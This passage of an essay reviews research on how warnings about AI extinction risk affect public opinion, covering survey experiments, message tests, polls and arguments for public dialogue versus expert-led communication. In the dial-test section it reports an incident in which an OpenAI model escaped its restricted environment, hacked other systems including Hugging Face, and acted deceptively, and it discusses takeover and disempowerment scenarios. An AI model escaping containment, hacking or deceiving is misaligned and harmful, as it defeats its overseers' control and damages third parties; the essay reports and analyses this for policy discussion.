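Larger experiments give stronger evidence that one-way messages can change beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

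The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

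Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common criticism that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the best evidence for distraction. After correction, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

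This is good evidence that worry about extinction doesn't simply displace other worries. But critics are often concerned with institutions, such as where funders put their money and what legislators have time for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result, which comes from an online survey using five headlines, leaves those questions open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

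The institutional version has its own gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a form of it in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract money, proponents would still have to show that the money kept anyone from dealing with bias or job losses. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but doubts that warnings about extinction explain their influence.

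Rating scales have another weakness here, because participants can rate every danger as serious. Distraction would be more likely to appear if they had to choose between dangers.

### Extinction against jobs and children

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children did nearly as well and more consistently, and those about existential risk ranked last.

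The paper defines mobilising the public in terms of actions like signing a petition or contacting a representative, but it didn't offer anyone a petition. It inferred what would mobilise people from which messages they preferred, and AI Impacts' music argument illustrates how far such preferences can be from real effects. The paper's focus groups give another reason for doubt. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People could therefore prefer a message about jobs to every alternative and still respond by retraining rather than contacting their representative.

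This kind of test also produces only relative scores, so some theme has to come last even if all six would work or none would. With three messages per theme, a single bad sentence can lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, its average was zero, because people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Better wording might have raised extinction's score too, although the theme ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

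Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. All three are plausible, but they acknowledge that no experiment has yet shown these effects in messages about AI. The weapons theme did moderately well even though it also concerns mass death. They also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success. They say it was an exception because many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, messages about AI extinction struggle more because the threat is unfamiliar than because it is frightening.

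The authors also have an interest in the result. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose earlier polling they use to argue for campaigns on jobs and relationships. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The test supports a strategy that the authors recommend and that some of these organisations could help carry out. But the authors also say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail.

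Their strategy is to build support around everyday harms and use it to pass laws that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules. They concede that it may not work. Politicians could respond to worries about children by only setting age limits on chatbots. A campaign like this would also ask people to support measures partly for reasons it chose not to lead with, and supporters who found out might feel misled.

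### Chief executives' warnings and a real incident

In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious describes trying a script that combined present harms with extinction. Participants in a dial test turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious held two rounds of tests in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

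The script began with current concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation. In July it used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to take the catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, the firm replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", with the kind of people who had earlier dismissed such dangers as conjecture now treating them as real.

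This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people respond to what is concrete, but it weakens their conclusion that extinction is a poor subject for campaigns. Their messages had to stand alone in a sentence or two, whereas Engagious led up to the danger and then gave an example. However, Engagious's evidence is weaker, because its memo includes neither the number of participants nor any scores. The firm also made other changes between rounds, including openly admitting that the risks sound like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. Campaigns can also use this approach only when a suitable incident has already happened.

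Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side and concluded that its arguments were weak. Participants didn't believe in miraculous gains in health or food production. But AI Impacts' counterarguments disputed the danger itself rather than promising benefits. A sceptic who explained why the escaped model was less alarming than it sounded might have been more persuasive.

In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction risk to win support for safety rules. Convincing them would still matter for policies that make sense only if the danger is very large, such as halting development of the most powerful systems.

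Engagious let people talk in focus groups, but used what they said to improve a script. The other researchers compared messages with other messages, or with no message. None of them randomly assigned some participants to discuss the same material with an expert who could answer them and be corrected in turn, so the small effects of static messages are not evidence that dialogue works better. Discussion might have moved people further, or it might have brought out more counterarguments and moved them back. These researchers also didn't test whether their messages made people trust experts more or see a resulting policy as more legitimate.

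### Belief without priority

In Jain's poll, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. AI was a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely and 5% to 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but the gap is small. If believing in the danger made people care about AI politics, the gap should be much larger.

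One possible reason is that many of them don't hold the belief very firmly. The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. In a Yahoo News poll from October 2025, reported by SmarterArticles, a majority of 1,770 adults thought AI would probably destroy humanity. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI. The newest large poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,202 adults in late September.

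| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

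The last two rows measure different things, so they don't show a surge from 27% to 73% over one summer. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, and "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than "likely". Other polls in September also found majorities who saw some danger, as reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which says about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

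People also agree rather easily that the world might end. In an older YouGov poll, 44% called AI a likely cause of human extinction, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. A contributor to *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of YouGov's polling on AI, compared this with climate change, saying that over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties had seen no great surge in support.

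Asking the same question over time gives a better idea of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Three years of warnings may have persuaded liberals but not conservatives, which would match what Engagious found when it quoted the chief executives. But liberals may also have turned against AI because a Republican administration was promoting it. Either way, the campaigns do not seem to have persuaded people across the political spectrum.

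In the Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 45% had none, which suggests why the chief executives make poor messengers. The poll also found that 52% worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own, so campaigns about loss of control focus on the danger that worries most Americans less. Still, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another September poll, Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

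AI was more prominent by the midterm elections in November, but still ranked well below other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Respondents could name as many issues as they liked, so the 35% can't be compared with the 6% who put AI in their top two in Jain's poll. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) also lists the economy, health care and Iran as the top issues in Gallup's polling.

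People who call AI an important issue don't necessarily mean extinction, either. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young people are increasingly concerned that AI will take jobs. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction as extremely important to their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. People can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use or noise without having any view on whether AI will escape human control.

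## What are the arguments for dialogue?

People can have good reasons to want a dialogue about AI risk even if it changes no more minds than an advertisement. In a 1990 article, Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, sorted the reasons for involving the public in decisions about environmental risk into three kinds. A normative reason is that leaving such decisions to technical experts conflicts with democratic ideals. A substantive reason is that ordinary people's judgements about risk are as sound as those of experts, or sometimes sounder. An instrumental reason is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results.

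The campaign guides to talking with friends recommend listening mostly for instrumental reasons, since the aim is to win the friend over. The arguments from values, consent and knowledge are mainly normative and substantive.

### The argument from values

Whether a risk is worth running depends on how likely and how bad the outcome is, but also on what the benefits are and who gets them. AI researchers may know more than anyone else about the likelihood. But their training does not teach them how much danger to accept for the sake of new medicines, or whether it is fair for a few companies to collect the gains while everyone shares the danger, so according to the argument from values, they have no special authority on those questions.

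Fiorino (1989), in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, gives the example of Americans who worried more about hazardous waste sites in their neighbourhoods than about radon, a natural radioactive gas, in their homes, although radon was the greater danger. Fiorino denied that this was irrational, because people were also judging what a hazard does to a community. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, lists other things that people are usually thought to care about, including whether a risk is voluntary and whether the authorities have earned their trust. These concerns may apply more to waste sites than to radon, which seeps out of the ground, because somebody chose where to put the waste.

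In *Democratising Risk*, a paper they reissued in 2024, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that researchers make value judgements before they estimate a risk, when they decide what counts as a catastrophe. Any estimate that experts then give the public already depends on those judgements. Both worked at university centres that study existential risk, so they were criticising their own field.

"Democratising Risk" calls the dominant outlook in existential risk studies the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that the best world is the one with the most total well-being (total utilitarianism), that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology (transhumanism), and that the far future can matter more than the present (strong longtermism). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers helped to found the field, defined existential risk to include the permanent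 and drastic loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". He counted failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology possible, as one form of that loss. By this definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would one that died out in a nuclear war.

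These values also shape the field's calculations of expected value, which multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite one in which Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, or 10⁵² people in expectation. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or one part in 10²⁰, would then be worth 10³² lives. About 8 billion people are alive today, so anyone who accepts the calculation could justify sacrificing many of them for a tiny gain in safety. But the calculation treats the absence of a possible person as a loss comparable to a death. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues instead that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Skill in machine learning doesn't settle this disagreement about whether preventing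 future lives is a wrong in itself.

Cremer and Kemp say that few people share the techno-utopian outlook, which is probably true, but their evidence is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas.

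The philosopher Toby Ord has a possible answer to Cremer and Kemp. In *The Precipice*, he leaves humanity's potential undefined and proposes making the world safe first, then holding a "Long Reflection" on what to do with that potential. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to their potential before deciding what it is. This is a good objection to treating dystopia or stagnation as categories of risk, but a weaker one to including extinction, which would end nearly every future that anyone wants. They accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. The 2023 survey of AI researchers covered extinction and permanent disempowerment, and did not count a lack of technological progress as a disaster.

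People's different values also lead them to disagree about remedies. Two people could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still disagree about a permanent ban on advanced AI. A transhumanist might see the ban as a catastrophe in itself, while someone content with present technology would lose little.

### Can people judge a risk before anyone explains it?

People can't weigh a risk they don't understand. Some of the Americans who rejected the 2023 extinction statement thought that a program can only do what its programmers tell it to. They didn't believe there was a danger of losing control of AI, so they weren't weighing that danger against AI's benefits. If experts need to correct that sort of belief first, public discussion may have to wait.

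Supporters of dialogue can accept this and still ask who decides what needs explaining. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* describes studies of the health effects of a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Many Nevadans also wanted to know how the site would affect the local economy, and thought it unfair to send the country's nuclear waste to a state that had no nuclear power plants. A clearer account of the health risks would not have addressed these concerns. The report recommends deliberation at every stage, including when officials decide what to study, although it adds that routine decisions may need very little.

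The Nevadans already had a rough idea of what nuclear waste was, but many people have no comparable idea of how an AI system could escape control. It might be sensible for experts to give a short explanation first, then take questions and let those guide what they explain next.

They would also first have to agree on what to say. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes research by Dorothy Nelkin on disputes over a nuclear plant in New York State and a new runway at Boston's airport. In both cases, disagreement among experts increased political activity, and people trusted the experts who supported their own position. AI researchers disagree at least as much, so an organiser's choice of which one explains "the facts" is itself contentious.

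The case for dialogue depends largely on whether experts can separate facts from values. Shrader-Frechette, in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, discusses reviewers who wanted risk assessments to separate conclusions based on facts from judgements. If that is possible, experts can estimate the risk among themselves and let the public decide what to do about it. Cremer and Kemp want a similar separation, but concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. Fiorino cites Harvey Brooks for the opposite view, that such disputes are "inherently value-laden" and that experts and generalists have to keep talking to each other. For AI, Brooks's view fits "permanent disempowerment" better than it fits extinction. Researchers can define extinction without consulting anyone, but whether people living comfortably under the direction of machines have lost something terrible is partly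 a question of values.

People who agree that science can't supply values may still want to inform the public rather than consult it. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees says that humanity needs to be guided by "values that science alone cannot provide". He also tells scientists to recruit charismatic people and the media to amplify their voices and "change the public mindset". He could be right on both points if the public mainly lacks facts, but if people know the facts and have different priorities from the scientists, scientists who set out to change their mindset are campaigning for their own values.

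### The argument from consent

People may take risks with their own lives, but they need a strong justification for imposing serious risks on others who haven't agreed to them. A company that builds an AI system capable of escaping human control would impose a risk on everyone, including people who never use the system, so everyone should have a say in whether the company builds it. This argument holds even if the public knows nothing that experts have missed, just as surgeons need consent from patients who know less than they do.

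Cremer and Kemp apply a similar argument to people who study existential risk. They point out that the field aims to influence the fate of humanity, yet most of its members work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from billionaires. They anticipate the objection that these people are scholars, not decision-makers, and answer that the scholars seek influence and have gained it. They cite a report by the UN Secretary-General that discussed existential risks, and Boris Johnson's reference to Ord's work while he was British prime minister.

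The influence has since grown. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the 2023 statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft a California bill on AI safety testing and legal liability, which the governor vetoed.

However, influencing people is different from imposing a risk on them. For example, nobody needs permission to warn others that a building is on fire. The argument from consent is therefore much stronger against AI companies than against researchers who warn about them, unless the researchers recommend measures that would endanger or burden other people.

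Bostrom has argued that if a future technology made it easy to destroy civilisation, preventing disaster might require worldwide surveillance. In one version, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for trouble and could send in the police. Cremer and Kemp call the harm that such measures might do "response risk", and worry that an aspiring dictator could use the threat of extinction to justify them. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which became the basis for a large expansion of surveillance. Bostrom's proposal responded to a hypothetical situation, but it illustrates their point well, since the people wearing the tags would bear most of the burden.

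Cremer and Kemp also complained in 2021 that the field hardly considered stopping dangerous technology and preferred to develop safer versions of it. That criticism is now out of date, because in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and some campaigners on extinction risk now want a halt. A halt needs public consent too, because it would deprive people of whatever benefits the technology might have brought.

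Their remedy is to send policy recommendations through deliberative assemblies and then wait for a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them. They adopt the political theorist Hélène Landemore's account of democracy, in which people with equal power deliberate and then combine their preferences, for example by voting.

### Whose consent would be enough?

A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, but nobody can opt out of the risk of human extinction. If everyone's consent were necessary, a single refusal would stop AI development. A majority vote would avoid this, but the people who lost the vote wouldn't have consented. Refusing to build AI also affects people who haven't consented, including patients who might have been cured, so the argument from consent, taken literally, would forbid every option.

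Its supporters can reply with a weaker claim, that people who bear a risk should have a fair share in the decision but not an individual veto. Democracies already make decisions about war and nuclear power this way, and the losers generally have some reason to accept the result. But another objection is that voters already have a share through elections and don't need a special dialogue about AI.

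A winning candidate learns little from an election about how much AI risk voters would accept, because few American voters rank AI among their top issues. Fiorino quotes the political economist Robert Reich's suggestion that officials should reserve public deliberation for decisions that are closely tied to social values or could greatly affect future generations. Decisions about AI extinction risk would qualify because they meet both criteria.

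A special process can also fail to reach the people who bear the risk. Fiorino describes a 1970s programme in North Carolina to plan how to reduce water pollution. It used 17 methods of participation, from newsletters and slide shows to workshops on goals. More than half of the participants represented an organised interest group, and participants as a whole had above-average social and economic status. For AI the problem is worse, because most of the people at risk live outside the countries that build the most capable systems. Even a perfectly run American or British assembly could represent only a small share of them. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels reports that Landemore has proposed a broader process, which would end in a global citizens' assembly.

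### The argument from knowledge

Estimates of AI risk depend on assumptions about economics, politics and the human mind as well as about computers. Experts with similar training are likely to take the same assumptions for granted. People with different backgrounds may notice what the experts have overlooked, so including them should produce better estimates and decisions.

In *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) argue that people planning for global risks treat disabled and marginalised people as a group to protect and forget that they can help. Their example is a school drama class that Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once visited. The students had to improvise a fire in a living room with a blind companion, and in every scene they rescued the blind person. But in a real fire, the lights may fail and the room may fill with smoke, and someone used to moving around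 without sight might be the best person to lead the others out.

They argue mostly that dialogue is useful, and say relatively little about rights. The more people who work on a problem, they argue, the better the chance of solving it. They suggest that those who best understand the harm AI can do may be prisoners, or people in wars where armies have used autonomous weapons. This is plausible for the harm AI does now, but such experience is little help in judging the risk of extinction.

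Another of their examples is Alan Turing, who warned in a 1951 radio lecture that machines might come to think better than people. Soon afterwards the British authorities prosecuted him for homosexuality, and he died in 1954. The case shows how much a field can lose through prejudice. But Turing was one of the world's leading experts on computers, so it supports choosing experts more fairly and is little evidence of what non-experts know.

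Cremer and Kemp make a more general claim about diversity, citing Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a mathematical model and in simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group of individually better ones. The better problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places, while members of a diverse group get stuck in different places and so can help each other. However, the agents in the model all recognise a better solution when one of them finds it. People discussing extinction can't check their answers that way, so they may not be able to tell an outsider's good idea from a bad one.

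### Would the public notice what experts miss?

The best evidence of overlooked assumptions comes from a review by Bareis and colleagues, who work in technology assessment and related fields. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and ended up with 81 papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of them read each paper, looking for claims that its authors relied on but didn't defend. Most of these authors were computer scientists or engineers, and very few discussed the chips, money and political support that advanced AI would need.

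They turned their findings into a list of questions for analysts, policy makers and academics. The public could ask some of these too, but could not always judge the answers.

| Assumption that Bareis and colleagues question | What a member of the public could contribute |
|---|---|
| Success in games and tests shows general ability | Ask what the tests leave out, especially from experience of doing the job |
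| Better performance will eventually bring consciousness or a will of its own | Ask why, though judging the answer takes some philosophy and computer science |
| Researchers can calculate the probability and date of a catastrophe | Ask where the numbers came from |
| AI can keep improving without running short of chips, money or political support | Ask what it would take, though engineers and economists would have to work it out |
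| The people giving the warning have no stake in it | Ask who pays them and who would benefit |

Asking where a number came from can be surprisingly effective. One paper in the review argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. A layperson who asked where that date came from would be asking the right question, and might be less embarrassed to ask it than a fellow researcher would.

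Unstated assumptions don't make a conclusion false, and Bareis and colleagues go too far when they say the feared futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible. A system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, for example, so the danger doesn't depend on the assumption they criticise most. They also left books and blogs out of their search, although they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place there, so they can't show that the field as a whole ignores chips or money. Some of the papers' doubts about further progress, such as the argument that improvements in computer hardware are slowing, predate two years of rapid advances in AI.

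Outsiders also make mistakes that insiders would catch at once. Bareis and colleagues credit the computer victory at the board game Go to "Aleph Alpha", a German AI company, but the winning program was DeepMind's AlphaGo. They also say that Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI development to go faster, helped to put existential risk at the centre of American policy, when he is among the best-known opponents of that concern. Neither error affects their main findings, but both illustrate the strongest objection to the argument from knowledge, which is that outsiders produce good and bad criticisms and it usually takes an expert to tell them apart.

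Supporters can reply that experts should do the sorting in public and give their reasons. But the review is itself expert criticism, by three researchers who had a coding sheet and the time to read 81 papers. It is a good case for inviting economists, philosophers and social scientists to examine AI extinction arguments, but a weaker case for inviting everybody. The mistake about peat in Cumbria was likewise a reason to consult a wider range of scientists.

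The public may be better at noticing when experts have answered the wrong question. The Nevadans found no error in the health studies of Yucca Mountain, but they pointed out that health was not their only concern. Researchers could fairly test this for AI by giving the same extinction argument to a panel of specialists from several fields and a panel of ordinary citizens, then comparing the problems each found. If the citizens found nothing that the specialists had missed, the argument from knowledge would justify wider peer review but not public dialogue.

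### If dialogue persuaded nobody

The argument that dialogue about AI wins people over is instrumental, so it depends on results. If experts held a hundred dialogues and nobody in the audience became more worried, campaigners who wanted dialogue for this reason would have no reason to continue. Another instrumental argument might survive, which is that dialogue helps people trust a decision enough to accept it. People do sometimes accept decisions they still disagree with, but whether dialogue earns that kind of trust is a separate question.

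The arguments from consent and from values would both hold even if dialogue failed to persuade people. A patient who listens to the surgeon and still refuses the operation has exercised a right, and the conversation wasn't wasted. The argument from values is that experts have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable, which doesn't depend on whether they persuade anyone.

The argument from knowledge depends on dialogue changing the experts' minds, not the public's. The dialogues would have worked if the experts corrected a mistaken assumption, even if none of the hundred audiences changed their views. If the experts didn't change their minds either, the argument would have failed in practice, however good the audiences' questions were.

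Values and consent are reasons to give people a say, but a referendum with a good leaflet would do that without dialogue. Dialogue has an advantage if it lets people ask about what the leaflet left out, so that they understand what they are agreeing to even when they don't change their minds. Renn and Schweizer (2008) say in *Inclusive Risk Governance* that their case for involving everyone who can contribute knowledge or values rests on a "normative belief".

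Cremer and Kemp give both normative and substantive reasons. They say that ordinary people should approve policies because they will bear the risk, and predict that democracy will produce safer decisions. As evidence, they cite research suggesting that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and surveys in which the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons. Their prediction could be wrong for AI. Citizens might hear all the evidence and vote to keep building more capable systems because they want the cures or money these could bring. Anyone who supports dialogue only because they expect the public to be cautious would then have no reason to support it, while someone who believes in consent would have to accept the vote.

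## What are the arguments for expert-led information?

The main arguments for expert-led information concern urgency, unequal knowledge, reach and clarity. Someone who thinks the public should have a say over AI can still want experts to do most of the talking, because people can't consent to a risk they have never heard of, and they might hear about it too late if the conversation is slow or muddled.

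### The argument from urgency

If AI could kill everyone within a few years, experts who believe this should say so at once, because consulting the public first could waste a year. A weather service likewise warns the coast about a hurricane without consulting the public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, takes roughly this view. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that there is unlikely to be time to introduce people to the subject gradually, over many years, through more familiar problems. In 2025, the heads of AI companies were saying that AIs better than human researchers could arrive in one to four years, and Soares adds that nobody knows that they are wrong.

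Storm warnings work well partly because forecasters have been right about earlier storms and people know what to do when they hear a warning. AI experts have no such record on extinction, and they disagree about what to do. Unlike a storm, advanced AI also arrives only if people build it. In these respects, AI risk is more like nuclear power, where people have long argued about what to build and on what terms.

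An emergency could still occur during that dispute. If an AI system were spreading through hospital computers, officials should tell people what to do and hold the discussion later. They could also discuss in advance who should issue such a warning and on what evidence.

MIRI's own timetable suggests that there has been time to do more than issue warnings. It has been raising the alarm for over two decades. In its communications strategy, published in May, MIRI (2024) wrote that time was running out and proposed a short book, which came out more than a year later. A citizens' assembly could have met in the meantime. *Frequently asked questions*, by Involve, a British charity that specialises in public participation, suggests about 32 hours of learning and discussion for a local assembly. Getting a government to act on the assembly's recommendations would take much longer, but so would getting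 it to act on a book's.

### How small a risk is worth raising?

A danger also has to be likely enough to warn about. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that this threshold is extremely low for human extinction. His rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

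Price uses air travel to set a crude upper limit on the risk of extinction that anyone should accept from AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If about three a year end in a serious accident, the risk is one in 12 million per flight, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, is 500,000 times higher than this limit. An Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of more than 10% within ten years, reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, is over a million times higher.

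The exact threshold is hard to set, but it hardly matters when the gaps are this large. Price's figure is a risk per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent. His rule could also justify a much lower number. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle. If the acceptable risk fell in proportion to the number of lives at stake, scaling from a crew of seven to eight billion people would give a limit of about 1 in 100 trillion.

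At that level, almost any story about the end of the world would demand attention, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that people then have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, and that the estimates for AI are far from tiny anyway. He also responds to the objection that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Risk managers, he says, usually have to work with imprecise and contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

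Price was criticising a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He thinks the editorial got the burden of proof wrong. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price says people who want to dismiss the danger of extinction need to be much surer of themselves than people who want to discuss it.

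Price's rule gives experts good reason to raise the subject without waiting for permission, but it doesn't tell them how much risk other people are willing to run. Discussion does little harm, and neither does an unnecessary heart test, but if a worldwide halt to AI proved unnecessary, patients whom AI would have helped to cure could die. In the online discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one reader who put the risk below 20% still opposed a shutdown, because they expected AI to save many people now alive and doubted that a pause would make it much safer. Another asked whether most people would accept a 20% chance of dying within five years in return for an 80% chance of longer life and much better technology, and suspected that half or more might refuse.

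### The argument from unequal knowledge

In Price's main example, managers should have listened to their experts. The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for its booster rockets, warned that freezing weather made the launch too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died.

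The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost with their crews, so the engineers were much closer. A public vote would have added nothing to the engineers' knowledge of how the shuttle's seals behave in the cold.

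Specialists can test some factual claims about AI, such as whether a model broke out of its restricted environment or can find a security flaw without help. An organiser who treated every participant's opinion on such a question as equally good would be misleading the participants.

However, most warnings combine facts with forecasts and value judgements. MIRI's 2024 strategy, for example, includes the fact that companies keep investing in more powerful AI. Its claim that building smarter-than-human misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) will kill everyone is a forecast, although MIRI calls it a "central truth". Its conclusion that governments should shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide also depends on a value judgement about how much people should give up for safety.

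Experts usually know more than other people about what goes into a forecast, but their forecasts can still be wrong. One critic in the discussion of MIRI's strategy complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a program that improved itself, had mocked the approach behind today's AI, and had underrated the importance of computing power. A defender replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps. For example, people can't foresee each move the chess program Stockfish will make, but they know it will beat a human. That confidence comes from many past games, though, and humanity has never faced a superintelligence.

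A third reader suggested a fairer test. Someone who can predict the distant future should usually be able to predict something about the years before it, just as climate models for 2100 also make predictions for 2040. The public could check some of these nearer predictions without being able to build a model, but would also need to know which assumptions matter most. For example, a commenter on *The Problem*, a longer statement of MIRI's case, objects that it relies on AI moving very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The commenter argues that if researchers had three years to work with near-human systems first, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over.

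MIRI is also inconsistent about how much expert opinion should count. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. But in its 2024 strategy, MIRI says it doesn't expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and doesn't need to. A sceptic could therefore ask MIRI the same question about those experts.

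The strategy is open to criticism from technical audiences, and describes discussions with them as "putting ourselves on trial". With everyone else, supporters are meant to find out where their friends and family "get stuck" and help them through. This division makes sense for claims about how AI systems work, but much less sense for the value judgements, because a friend who disagrees with those may not be stuck.

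### The argument from reach

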